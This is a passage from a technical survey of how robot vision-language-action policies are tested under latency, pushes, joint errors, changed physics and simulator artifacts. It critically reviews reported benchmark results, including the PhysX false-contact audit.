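GR00T's low success with moving plates and baskets is therefore partly due to the same sensitivity to new positions that LIBERO-PRO found in other policies. This sensitivity also distorts the fitted model. GR00T's value of a for set-down is −1.00, which would mean that older observations help. MolmoAct2 did better when the plate moved at 2.5 centimeters per second (100 percent) than when it was nearly still (74 percent). It tended to leave the bowl on the rim, and a moving plate dragged the bowl onto itself. A tester who compared moving targets only with the original static layouts would misjudge the effect of motion on both policies.

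If nothing in the scene moves, a test does not show the effect of latency on a robot that waits, because the observation is still correct when the robot acts on it. Latency can still lower success if the robot keeps moving. With nearly static targets and a latency of 250 milliseconds, π0.5's success on release stayed at 91 percent when it waited but fell to 76 percent with either kind of asynchronous execution. After the first chunk, an asynchronous robot executed only the sixth to tenth actions of each chunk, which the policy has to predict further ahead. The model does not predict this drop because it treats latency only as a faster target, and speeding up a nearly static target changes very little.

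### Checks in Isaac Sim and on a real arm

Wen and colleagues repeated two of the tasks in Isaac Sim with DynamicVLA, a policy trained on moving objects. A latency of 240 milliseconds did not reduce success on nearly static targets when the robot waited. But it lowered the target speed at which half of the episodes failed, from 0.21 to 0.13 meters per second for release and from 0.080 to 0.047 meters per second for grasping. A target was therefore about as hard with the latency as one moving 1.6 times as fast without it for release, and 1.7 times as fast for grasping.

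However, DynamicVLA's grasping suffered mainly from pauses (b = 1.37), which hardly affected π0.5's grasping (b = 0.07). So the task alone doesn't determine whether old observations or pauses matter more. The simulator, the policy and the details of the task all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

Continuous execution also caused a new kind of failure, in which the robot opened its gripper while the can was still far from the box. With a nearly static box and a latency of 120 milliseconds, DynamicVLA succeeded in only 73 percent of release episodes, compared with 99.5 percent for lazy execution. Of its 54 failures, 36 were early releases of this kind.

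The physical test ran the MolmoAct2 policy on an SO-101, a small, inexpensive arm, with a motor to pull the target along a straight 30-centimeter path. The policy had a median latency of 209 milliseconds, so the test could not include a run without latency and instead used total latencies of 267, 367 and 467 milliseconds. The arm succeeded in all five attempts at every setting with a static target.

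At 2 centimeters per second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced successful grasps of a small bag from three out of five to zero, and successful drops into a moving bowl from five to three. When the bowl moved at 5 centimeters per second and the latency was 267 milliseconds, waiting succeeded twice, lazy execution four times and continuous execution five times.

Each setting had only five attempts. If waiting and continuous execution were equally good, seven successes in ten attempts would still favor continuous execution this strongly by chance about one time in twelve. The results all differ in the same direction as in simulation, which is reasonable evidence that latency harms real robots in the same way. They don't confirm the size of the effect, because the physical tasks, speeds and latencies differ from the simulated ones.

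### Benchmarks where latency seems to matter little

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly different conclusion in *RoboDyna*. They tested three policies on tasks with rolling, bouncing and sliding objects, first with the simulator paused during computation and then with the measured latency added. Average success changed by at most 3 points.

The length of the action chunks helps explain this. In RoboDyna, π0.5 executes all 50 actions of a chunk before it uses a new observation, and each action lasts 60 milliseconds. By the formula above, its observations are 1.47 seconds old on average even without latency, so its latency of 109 milliseconds adds only 7 percent to their average age. In VLALagBench, a latency of 100 milliseconds doubles the average age. All three policies also failed more than 80 percent of the time in RoboDyna, so latency could not lower their success rates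 much.

More individual episodes changed outcome than the small average changes suggest. Out of 700 pairs of episodes with the same seed, the outcome changed in 85 for π0.5, 63 for X-VLA and 34 for FastWAM. For π0.5, roughly 53 of these were lost successes and 32 were new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a delay can make an action come at the wrong time in one episode and at the right time in another. This is plausible, but policies like π0.5 start each chunk from random numbers, so some outcomes might also change if the paused episodes were run again. Li and colleagues don't report rerunning them, so it is unclear how many of the 85 changes are due to latency.

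Chen, Zhang and Li introduce ReflexBench, a benchmark of six tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a ball. They improved a policy step by step on one task, picking up a cube from a conveyor belt. Training the policy to predict future images raised success from 36.8 to 62.8 percent with almost no change in latency. Giving it two successive images then raised success to 71.7 percent, even though latency grew from 83 to 125 milliseconds.

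Chen, Zhang and Li then cut the latency to 65 milliseconds, and success rose by 2.1 points to 73.8 percent. They take this as evidence that lower latency is particularly important, but the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between their runs (4.1 points). Their results more strongly support the idea that a policy can compensate for latency by anticipating motion.

### Methods for acting during the computation

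Several groups have developed methods that let a robot keep moving without losing accuracy. In May 2026, Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four of them using the same code and the same underlying policies:

- **IT-RTC** fixes the actions that the robot will execute during the computation and fills in the rest of the new chunk to match them.
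- **TT-RTC** trains the policy to do this itself, which avoids extra computation later.
- **VLASH** tells the policy where the robot will be when the new chunk starts.
- **A2C2** adds a small network that corrects every action using the latest observation.

The table gives approximate success rates for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO, from 400 episodes per setting. The ranges cover versions trained with different maximum delays.

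| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 61% | 10–12% |
| IT-RTC | 75% | 20% |
| TT-RTC | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Agouzoul writes that the ranking "inverts almost completely" as the delay grows. IT-RTC drops from first to last among the four, but A2C2 stays near the top throughout. The reversal also requires long delays. At 20 commands a second, a 20-step delay lasts one second, whereas Agouzoul's slowest example of a real installation, a distant cloud server reached over 4G, has a latency of 273 milliseconds. A2C2 overtakes IT-RTC at about 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds.

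VLASH had an unfair advantage on LIBERO. It normally estimates the robot's future state from the actions already under way, but Agouzoul's version used true future states from recorded demonstrations. No real robot has this information, so Agouzoul treats the VLASH results as an upper limit. A2C2 may also have had a smaller advantage, since its correcting network always received the current observation and the simulation added no delay for that network's computation.

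The steep losses without compensation may also be exaggerated. In the LIBERO test, as Agouzoul describes it, the policy receives an observation from several steps ago, and the robot executes the resulting chunk of actions from the start. This resembles the harsh test in *Homeward*, where the robot repeats movements it has already made.

Comparing methods at equal delays also favors methods that add delay of their own. On Agouzoul's hardware, IT-RTC took 64.5 milliseconds longer per chunk than the uncompensated policy, which is more than one 50-millisecond step at 20 commands a second.

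Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same method, which they call RTC, on a physical Franka arm, where it added 55 to 64 milliseconds to the latency. When they injected a further 75 or 150 milliseconds, its performance fell sharply, while a robot that kept moving without compensation did comparatively well. In Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, adding RTC to their own policy made no difference without delay and raised success slightly at the longest delay, from 77.9 to 79.1 percent. Kinetix imposed the same delay on every method, so RTC's extra computation did not add to its delay there.

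### Delays that vary

All of these sweeps hold the latency constant within an episode, but real latency varies, especially over a network. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) describes a simulation of robots that share a policy on a remote server. For each message, the simulation draws a new delay from a distribution with a fixed median and an adjustable tail of slow messages. Moderate variation did little harm, because the robots had queued actions to execute while they waited for a late message. Raising the median from 25 to 500 milliseconds steadily increased how often the robots ran out of actions.

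Drawing each delay independently can make this queue look safer than it is, because congestion affects neighboring messages alike. Suppose 5 percent of messages are slow, and the queue lasts through two slow messages in a row but not three. If the delays are independent, the probability that a given message starts a run of three slow ones is 1 in 8,000. If half of all slow messages are followed by another slow one, the probability rises to 1 in 80, even with the same 5 percent of messages slow.

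The policy's computing time also leaves out some delays. Wang, Zhang and colleagues exclude the time the camera takes to deliver an image, and motors take time to respond to a command. To measure the total, a tester can command a sudden movement and count the milliseconds until it appears in the camera image. The tester can take the computing and network delays from a log of a few hours of normal operation. Replaying stretches of this log in the simulator, in their original order, keeps the slow messages clustered as they were on the real network.

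## Simulation tests with pushes, motor errors and changed physics

A policy can locate the cube correctly and react in time but still drop it. Someone may bump the arm, the joints may not move as far as the policy commands, or the cube may be heavier or more slippery than usual. Testers simulate these problems with pushes, execution errors and changed physics.

| Test | Example | What the program changes |
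|---|---|---|
| Push | Something knocks the cube sideways | Adds a force to the cube or to a link of the arm for a short time |
| Execution error | The gripper moves 8 mm after a command to move 10 mm | Alters the command, the joint torques or the joint positions |
| Changed physics | The cube's friction coefficient is 0.25 instead of 0.5 | Sets a different value in the physics engine, usually at reset |

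### How hard to push

To define a push, the tester chooses its force, direction, point of application, starting time and duration. For an object that can move freely,

change in velocity = force × duration / mass

It is best to choose a displacement that could happen in practice and calculate the force of the push from it, because even a small force can move a light object too far. A force of 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-liter bottle of water, acting on a 100-gram cube for 50 milliseconds adds 5 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 2.5 meters per second, ignoring friction. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.5 between cube and table, the cube slides more than half a meter, probably out of the arm's reach. With the same friction and duration, a push of 1.1 newtons moves it a little under 2 centimeters, which is a much better test of whether the policy detects the change and adjusts.

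Once the gripper holds the cube, the push needed to make it slip depends on the grip. With the earlier grip of 1.5 newtons per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction can resist 1.5 newtons in total. The cube weighs 1 newton, and forces at right angles combine as √(1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.5, so the cube slips when a horizontal push along the finger surfaces exceeds about 1.1 newtons.

Physics engines differ in how long an applied force lasts. PyBullet clears it after every step, so a program must reapply the force for 12 consecutive steps to produce a 50-millisecond push. Applying it only once delivers a twelfth of the intended push. MuJoCo keeps applying the force until the program removes it, so a short push becomes a constant one if the program never does. Logging the cube's velocity before and after the push reveals both mistakes.

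Starting the push at a fixed time can also make the comparison between policies unfair. Two seconds into the episode, a fast policy may already be lifting the cube while a slow one is still approaching it. Triggering the push by an event, such as the cube leaving the table, tests both policies at the same stage of the task.

In a LIBERO test, Guo and colleagues pushed the robot rather than the object. Each push applied a force of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load, along one fixed axis for three to seven time steps. The pushes came at random intervals of 40 to 50 steps. π0's success rate fell from 96.0 to 37.1 percent. RobustVLA, which was trained without pushes, did only slightly better at 40.8 percent.

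It is hard to tell how severe these pushes were because "timesteps" could mean control steps or physics steps. LIBERO normally runs 25 physics steps of 2 milliseconds in each control step. A typical push therefore lasts 250 milliseconds if the timesteps are control steps, but only 10 milliseconds if they are physics steps, in which case it changes the arm's momentum one twenty-fifth as much. Guo and colleagues left pushes out of their physical tests because the forces could damage the robot, so there is no real-robot result to compare with the 37.1 percent.

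An older experiment shows that recovery depends on how often a policy can correct itself. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) trained simulated arms on precise assembly tasks, such as screwing a leg into a table. Their standard policy executed eight actions, usually 0.8 seconds of motion, before it used a new observation. They then added a small network, trained by trial and error, that corrected each action based on the latest state, and called the combination ResiP.

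The test of these policies disturbed a random 1 percent of the objects at every step, so at 10 steps a second each object was knocked about every 10 seconds. Each policy ran for 1,024 episodes with the disturbances and 1,024 without. The disturbances lowered ResiP's success rate by 12 percentage points and those of the policies that committed to whole chunks by 19 to 26. One of the chunked policies had the same kind of correcting network as ResiP but corrected a whole chunk at once, which suggests that ResiP's smaller drop came from correcting more often. With this many episodes, the standard error of the difference between two such drops is at most about 3 points.

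ResiP received the exact positions of all objects, which a physical robot would not have, so it registered every knock immediately. Ankile and colleagues describe the disturbances as forces but don't give their size in newtons. They say only that the disturbances correspond to the random offsets at the start of an episode, which are distances, so a tester can't reproduce the same push on a real table.

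### Random errors in the commands

The easiest way to simulate an execution error is to add random numbers to the policy's actions. When Guo and colleagues added noise of 2.5 percent of the action range, π0's success rate fell to 52.4 percent. With 5 percent noise, π0 failed completely. They suggest that a policy trained on a fixed set of demonstrations has seen few examples of recovering from errors, so one wrong movement leads to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes.

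In LIBERO, each component of an action runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 1 commands a movement of 5 centimeters or a rotation of 0.5 radians. Noise of 2.5 percent of this range is 0.05, or 2.5 millimeters or 1.4 degrees per control step. This is small for a single step, but the arm receives 20 commands a second.

Guo and colleagues also compared five forms of error. The table gives success rates in percent.

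| Error | Size | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Up to ±0.04 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0.3 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| Constant bias | 0.03 in every component | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| Random flips | 5% chance of jumping to an extreme value | 52.7 | 58.7 |
| Sudden spikes | 5% chance of a change of 1 | 51.7 | 59.7 |

The constant bias hurt performance far more than the uniform noise, although the noise was often larger. If nothing corrects it, the bias adds up to 30 millimeters along each axis after one second. The uniform noise typically adds up to about 5 millimeters because random errors partly cancel, as they do with camera errors.

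However, the results are not entirely consistent. π0 failed completely with noise of 0.1 (5 percent), yet it succeeded in 31.4 percent of episodes with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is several times larger. Guo and colleagues don't explain this. Their results are good evidence that small, persistent errors in the actions are harmful, but 5 percent is not a reliable threshold for total failure.

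On their physical arm, they changed the motor calibration and interfered with the communication link instead of adding random numbers. The policies without robust training then grasped imprecisely and sometimes knocked over the bowl. This kind of test is more realistic, but the size of the resulting errors is harder to measure.

### Errors that come from the joints

*Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) argues that real execution errors are structured rather than random. The effect of a worn gear depends on which way the joint last turned. A heavy load causes larger errors when the arm is stretched out. A small error at the shoulder moves the hand much further than the same error at the wrist. Adding noise to the hand's commanded movement doesn't reproduce any of these effects.

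Their benchmark, RoboStress, adds four kinds of error to the joints of the simulated arm in LIBERO. Friction opposes the joint's motion and is strongest near standstill. With ω for the joint's speed,

friction torque = −sign(ω) × [F_c + (F_s − F_c) × e^(−(ω/ω_s)²)] − σω

Here F_s is the friction near standstill, F_c is the lower friction once the joint moves, ω_s sets how quickly friction drops from F_s to F_c as the joint speeds up, and σ scales the resistance that grows with speed. A small correction may therefore be too weak to overcome F_s and move the joint.

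The gravity error represents a controller that misjudges the weight of the arm or its load. It is a fixed fraction of the torque needed to hold the arm up:

gravity error = β × gravity torque

With backlash, the link stays still until the motor has turned more than a distance B past it, and then follows B behind. The last error is compliance, which means that the joint bends under load like a damped spring:

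M × acceleration + D × velocity + K × deflection = −load torque

M, D and K are the joint's effective inertia, damping and stiffness. Once the joint settles, the deflection is the load divided by K. If K is 1,200 newton-meters per radian, a load of 20 newton-meters bends the joint by 0.017 radians, and a hand 60 centimeters from the joint moves by 1 centimeter.

RoboStress recalculates these errors every 2 milliseconds. It adds friction and gravity errors to the joint torques, and backlash and compliance to the joint positions. The table gives the settings for the four joints nearest the base and π0's success rate with each error alone. Without these errors, π0 succeeded in 91.1 percent of episodes.

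| Error | Normal size | Size in the test | Success of π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction near standstill | 3.5 N·m | 7.0 N·m | 36.8% |
| Gravity error | 5–10% of gravity torque | 20–40% | 21.1% |
| Backlash | ±0.05° | ±0.75° | 68.0% |
| Stiffness | 6,000 N·m/rad | 1,200 N·m/rad | 74.1% |

The benchmark then combines the errors into seven scenarios. Lee and colleagues also developed self-compensation, a method that compares the commanded movement with the executed one and keeps training a small part of the policy while the robot works. If a 10-millimeter command produced an 8-millimeter movement, the new target for that situation is 12 millimeters. The table compares this method with two kinds of robust training for π0.5, again in percent.

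| Scenario | π0.5 | Trained with random action noise | Trained like RobustVLA | Self-compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| Heavy payload | 44.1 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 56.8 |
| Friction rises during the episode | 54.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| Backlash rises during the episode | 83.4 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| Worn gears | 33.2 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
| Worn gears and bearings, all joints | 29.5 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 38.6 |
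| Worn gears and bearings, shoulder | 43.9 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 51.2 |
| Worn gears and bearings, elbow | 55.6 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 62.3 |
| Average of the seven scenarios | 49.1 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 56.6 |

Training with random action noise raised π0.5's average by only 1.9 points and lowered π0's average from 41.7 to 39.8 percent. These results support the argument that random noise is a poor substitute for joint errors.

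It is less certain that a worn arm would really halve π0.5's success rate, because the result depends heavily on the sizes chosen for the simulated disturbances. With self-compensation, π0.5 succeeded in 84.3 percent of heavy-payload episodes at the mildest of five levels and 56.8 percent at the strongest. Lee and colleagues did compare the heavy-payload scenario with a physical arm. They replayed a movement three times on an arm carrying a bowl with 1 kilogram of weights, then adjusted their payload model to match the measured deviations. The adjusted model matched these deviations more closely than Gaussian noise did and reproduced their rise after the grasp. But they fitted only the payload model to the measurements, not the noise, so the comparison favors their model.

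Two simplifications could also affect the results. RoboStress calculates the joint readings after it has applied backlash and compliance, so the policy receives the link's true position. On an arm that measures the angle at the motor, the readings would miss part of these errors, and self-compensation could not correct that part. The simulation also shifts the joint positions directly instead of through forces, which might push a finger into an object during contact.

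### Two physical arms

Lee and colleagues then tested self-compensation on two Piper arms, one new and one in use for a year, without injecting any errors. Each policy made 25 attempts at each of four tasks, three with a bowl and one with a drawer.

| Policy | New arm | Year-old arm |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| π0.5 trained like RobustVLA | 52% | 50% |
| π0.5 with self-compensation | 76% | 74% |
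| π0 | 40% | 38% |
| π0 with self-compensation | 72% | 71% |

Each figure is based on 100 episodes, so gains of more than 30 points are far too large to be chance. The RoboStress results correctly predicted that self-compensation would help, but these gains are about four times the average of 7.5 points that π0.5 gained in that benchmark.

The physical tests provide little evidence about the effects of wear. The average difference between commanded and executed movement was 32.9 percent of the command on the new arm and 35.0 percent on the old one, and their success rates were almost the same. Ordinary motor lag probably accounts for part of the movement difference, since Lee and colleagues compared each commanded position with the position measured one control step later. A year of use evidently did not cause losses close to those in the worn-joint scenarios, though a factory arm might wear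 much faster.

### Changing friction, mass and motor inertia

Changing a physics parameter may not have the effect the tester intends. By default, MuJoCo sets the friction between two surfaces to the larger of their two coefficients. If the fingers have a coefficient of 1, lowering the cube's from 0.5 to 0.25 has no effect on the grip. Bullet multiplies the two values, so the same change halves the friction. MuJoCo also stores an object's mass separately from its rotational inertia, so doubling only the mass makes the cube harder to lift but no harder to turn.

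Changes to the arm itself can cause failures even when the policy is perfect. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *APEX* by replaying expert movements in ManiSkill without a policy. The arm had to insert a peg into a hole with 3 millimeters of clearance, and they made its motor controller slightly too weak. They varied the joint friction and, separately, the armature, which is the inertia that a motor's spinning rotor adds to its joint. They repeated the runs with APEX, a method that adjusts each command according to how far the arm is from where it should be.

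| Parameter | Range | Success of direct replay | Success with APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint friction coefficient | 0 to 30 | Falls from 20% to 7% | 80–87% |
| Armature | 0 to 0.30 kg·m² | 20–23% | 80–90% |

The armature range extends to twice the upper end of what is typical for a Franka arm, so the flat result suggests that this parameter matters little here. But direct replay already failed in about 80 percent of episodes before any change, so its success rate had little room to drop. The effect of friction is also uncertain. All these percentages are consistent with 30 episodes per setting, the number used in a related experiment in the same paper. If that number applies here, the fall from 20 to 7 percent means six successes became two. The average tracking error is better evidence. It rose from 20.6 to 26.4 milliradians with direct replay but stayed near 19 with APEX.

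APEX improved success much less on hardware than in simulation. On a physical UR5 arm, it reduced the tracking error but raised the number of successes only from 55 to 59 out of 120 across three tasks and two policies. The success rate rose in four of the six task-policy combinations and fell in two. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues had deliberately mismatched the controller, which gave APEX more to correct.

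In *TAM*, Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026) ran policies designed for an idealized simulated arm on a physical Franka Panda. A policy for pushing a box succeeded in 84.0 percent of simulated episodes but in only 10 of 21 physical trials. With TAM, a module that corrects the joint torques, it succeeded in 16 of 21. Since TAM doesn't change the camera or the policy, the improvement suggests that the arm's dynamics caused much of the loss, although 21 trials is a small sample. In a separate test without TAM, an unknown 1-kilogram payload increased the hand's tracking error from 4.1 to 6.0 centimeters. Testers can use physical measurements like this to choose the size of a simulated change.

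The timing of the change also matters. Son and colleagues abruptly changed the simulated arm's parameters during a movement. Without correction, the joints were off by about 14 degrees. TAM eventually reduced this error to 1.8 degrees, but recovery took 4.6 seconds, or 1.7 seconds for a version with additional training. A test that changes parameters only at reset can miss this slow recovery, because an adaptive method may have finished adjusting before the arm reaches the cube.

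### Searching for failures

Varying one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when certain values combine, such as when a cube is both heavy and slippery. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since eight parameters with ten values each give 100 million combinations. The tester can either sample combinations at random or use earlier results to choose which ones to test next.

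Suppose that 2 percent of the cubes in a warehouse are very slippery, and that a policy drops half of these and none of the others. Its true failure rate is 1 percent, so 1,000 random episodes will produce about 10 failures. A search might find its first failure within 100 episodes and, because that cube was slippery, use slippery cubes in the other 900, which would produce about 450 more failures. These are far more useful for finding out why the policy drops cubes. But the search's failure rate of about 45 percent overstates the true rate, because the search chose slippery cubes 45 times as often as they occur. To estimate the true rate from such counts, testers need to know how common each condition is.

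In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026), of the company AgentAI, tested a scripted pick-and-place controller on a simulated Franka arm in Isaac Sim. Kim used a two-stage search to find the boundary between success and failure across eight parameters, including friction, mass, object size and errors in the joint positions.

1. The first stage spread 10,000 episodes evenly over the full ranges with Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each continuous parameter's range into as many slices as there are episodes and uses every slice once.
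2. Kim then divided each continuous range into ten bins and kept those with success rates between 30 and 70 percent. The second stage ran another 10,000 episodes within these narrower ranges, with extra episodes for heavy, slippery objects.

The first stage produced 6,668 failures and the second only 3,615. The full ranges were mostly too hard for the controller, so moving toward the boundary meant moving to easier conditions. A search for failures would have moved toward harder ones. The same robot and controller succeeded in 33.3 percent of tests in the first stage, 63.9 percent in the second and 48.6 percent overall. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the controller would succeed in a particular factory.

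From the combined data, Kim fitted a formula for the friction coefficient μ at which an object of mass m, in kilograms, has a 50 percent chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 100-gram object, this gives a friction coefficient of 0.43. For 1 kilogram it gives 0.82, although the paper states 0.62. The curve also depends on how Kim sampled the other six parameters. At a coefficient of 0.43, two fingers each pressing with 1.2 newtons can hold a 100-gram cube. Many failures near the curve therefore probably have causes other than a slippery surface, such as obstacles or joint errors.

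It is also unclear how much the second stage helped. Only 31.1 percent of its episodes fell in the intended zone, fewer than the roughly 40 percent that Kim expected from uniform sampling within the narrower ranges. With the combined data, the probability that a failure-prediction model ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success rose from 75.4 to 78.0 percent. But this model had twice as much data, and a fair comparison would use the second 10,000 episodes for more random sampling.

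Kim also tested seven VLAs on 68 Isaac Sim scenes. None ever succeeded, while the scripted controller succeeded every time. One, a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65 percent of episodes on LIBERO's spatial tasks. Kim attributes its failure in Isaac Sim to differences between the simulators, such as their rendering and contact physics.

The action scale may be a simpler explanation. Kim's program converts an action of 1 into a movement of 2 centimeters or a rotation of 0.05 radians, compared with 5 centimeters and 0.5 radians in LIBERO. Unless another part of the program corrects for this, the policy's movements were 2.5 times too short and its rotations 10 times too small. The objects and camera views also differed. Replaying the actions of a successful LIBERO episode in Isaac Sim would show whether the hand follows the same path, and so separate an error in the test program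 from a weakness of the policy.

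## Audits of the simulators: false contacts, wrong scoring and measured physical error

The tests described so far rely on the physics engine to move objects correctly and on the success checker to score the result accurately. In October and November 2026, two research groups audited these parts of several widely used benchmarks. They found that the engine had caused some of the failures, and that some runs counted as successes even though the robot had not completed the task.

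### A can that shoots out of its basket

In one task from RoboTwin, the collection for two-armed robots, the robot has to put a can in a basket. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a policy called LingBot-VA places the can correctly and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second in a single 4-millisecond physics step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the checker records a failure. The simulated can weighs 10 grams, so the jump adds about 2.4 joules of energy with no physical source.

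Zhou and colleagues call this a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for. The jump is too quick for the camera to capture, so a video doesn't show what caused it.

To find such events, they wrote SimuGuard, a program that records every physics step while the benchmark runs as usual. It flags an object that meets three conditions:

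1. The object touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 meters per second, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 meters per second in one step. It must also travel at least 4 centimeters soon afterwards.
2. Its peak speed is more than 1.5 times what it could have gained by falling, which is √(2 × gravitational acceleration × height dropped).
3. Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of anything that passed on a push from the robot, such as a basket that the robot shoves with the bread inside.

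The second condition matters most when robots drop objects on purpose. In a task with bottles and a dustbin, the first condition alone flagged 20 ordinary drops, and adding the second removed all 20 flags.

LingBot-VA ran on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. Artifacts were most common in five tasks where the robot places an object into a thin-walled container, such as a basket or another bowl. Of the policy's 44 failures on these tasks, 40 contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. Five robotics engineers watched clips from the can task without knowing which ones SimuGuard had flagged, and they judged 37 of the 40 flagged events physically implausible.

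An artifact in a failed episode may not have caused the failure, because the policy might have failed anyway. In the five container tasks, 19 successful episodes also contain an artifact. Most of these are from the can task, where the can sometimes lands back in the basket.

### Replaying an episode with one change

SimuGuard can test the cause by replaying the episode. It rebuilds the scene from the seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first physics step, without running the policy. The replays matched the recordings in every digit for all 96 RoboTwin failures tested and for 25 episodes replayed on a different machine.

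Exact replay depends on the hidden data discussed earlier. In LIBERO, all 400 replays matched when SimuGuard restored the starting guess of MuJoCo's solver, and none of 33 matched when it didn't. In PhysX, restoring a saved state during contact led to differences of millimeters to centimeters, so SimuGuard always replays from the beginning.

The next step is to change one setting and see whether the outcome changes. A change applied from the start also affects the grasp and everything after it. Replays with such a change turned even failures without an artifact into successes, so they couldn't identify the cause. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the change only 0.1 seconds before the artifact and checked that everything up to that point was identical.

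Limiting the depenetration velocity, the speed at which PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart, was the most effective of the three changes compared this way. With a limit of 1 meter per second, 18 of the 21 can-task failures with an artifact became successes. Making the can ten times heavier turned 14 of them into successes, and giving the solver more iterations turned 12.

A shorter version of the test limited only the ejected object, and only for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. As a control, the same short limit was applied to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed. The rescued episodes are therefore good evidence that the way PhysX separates objects determined their outcomes.

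### The threshold behind the false contact

But the can and the basket wall were not actually overlapping. PhysX represents both as collections of small convex pieces and searches for the closest points between two pieces. Its search method, called GJK, narrows down the answer with the help of triangles, and it discards triangles that are too thin or small for reliable calculation. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

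|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

Lengths are in meters, and |ab × ac| is twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimeters, the left side of the inequality is (0.018 × 0.018)² ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX discards the triangle even though it is usable.

The search then stops early and can return points that are not the closest. As a result, PhysX may use a face on the wrong side of the basket wall and report the gap plus the thickness of the wall piece as an overlap. In the example episode, the two pieces were 21 millimeters apart, but PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 millimeters. The median reported overlap in the can task was 21.5 millimeters. The solver removes the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second for a 21.5-millimeter overlap.

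PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, so it discards a triangle of the same shape only if its sides are shorter than about a third of a millimeter. Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions from 20 false contacts and 4 real overlaps into the collision code. The code reported contact in all 24 cases with the old threshold, but only in the 4 real overlaps with the new one.

They then changed this one number in RoboTwin's engine and ran new episodes of the five container tasks. LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The successes of HyVLA, a VLA, rose from 269 to 290 out of 300. Both gains are more than twice their standard error. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed, going from 721 to 719 successes out of 780.

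### Correcting a score without repairing the engine

A tester who can't repair the engine can try to correct the success rate afterwards. In the original audit of the container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes. SimuGuard flagged 59 episodes, including 19 successes. The corrected success rate could range from 75.8 percent (197/260), if all the flagged episodes had failed, to 98.5 percent (256/260), if all had succeeded. The table gives four estimates.

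| Score | Treatment of flagged episodes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Counted as recorded | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Replaced by a replay with the short limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Left out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes | Not used; the policy runs again with the limit always on | 87.1% | 78.4% |

For LingBot-VA, the replays turned 21 of 40 failures into successes but also 10 of 19 successes into failures. Zhou and colleagues prefer this score because it keeps the policy's recorded actions and changes very little else.

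However, results from the repaired engine suggest that the replay score corrects too little. In that engine, LingBot-VA reached 98 percent and HyVLA 96.7 percent, both close to the exclusion score. The short limit slows the can but leaves the false contact in place. The policy may also have chosen the actions recorded after the artifact in response to the can having moved. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same 40 failures in the repaired engine, 34 succeeded.

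Excluding flagged episodes still isn't safe in general, because it assumes that they would otherwise have been as easy as the rest. That could be wrong for another task. Keeping the limit on throughout is worse because it also affects normal contacts. In one task, this cut LingBot-VA's successes from 18 to 10 out of 20.

The choice of score also affects which policy ranks higher. HyVLA leads LingBot-VA by 7 points in the reported scores but trails by 2 points under exclusion. In a comparison of five models with 100 episodes each, HyVLA came first in the original engine. In the repaired engine, the models ranked in the same order as in trials on a real robot, with HyVLA fourth.

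This agreement is fragile because HyVLA was only one success behind the third-placed model in both settings, with 94 against 95 out of 100 in simulation and 20 against 21 out of 30 on the robot. Including its other 200 episodes in the repaired engine raises its simulated success rate to 96.7 percent, above that model's 95 percent. The repair clearly changed the success rates, but these samples are too small to rank the four best models reliably.

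### Milder ejections in MuJoCo and Bullet

Engines also differ in how forcefully they push apart objects that actually overlap. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, without a robot, and the can and basket overlapped in nearly all of them. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 meter per second and moved at least 4 centimeters.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Median exit speed |
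|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, limit of 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, limit of 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
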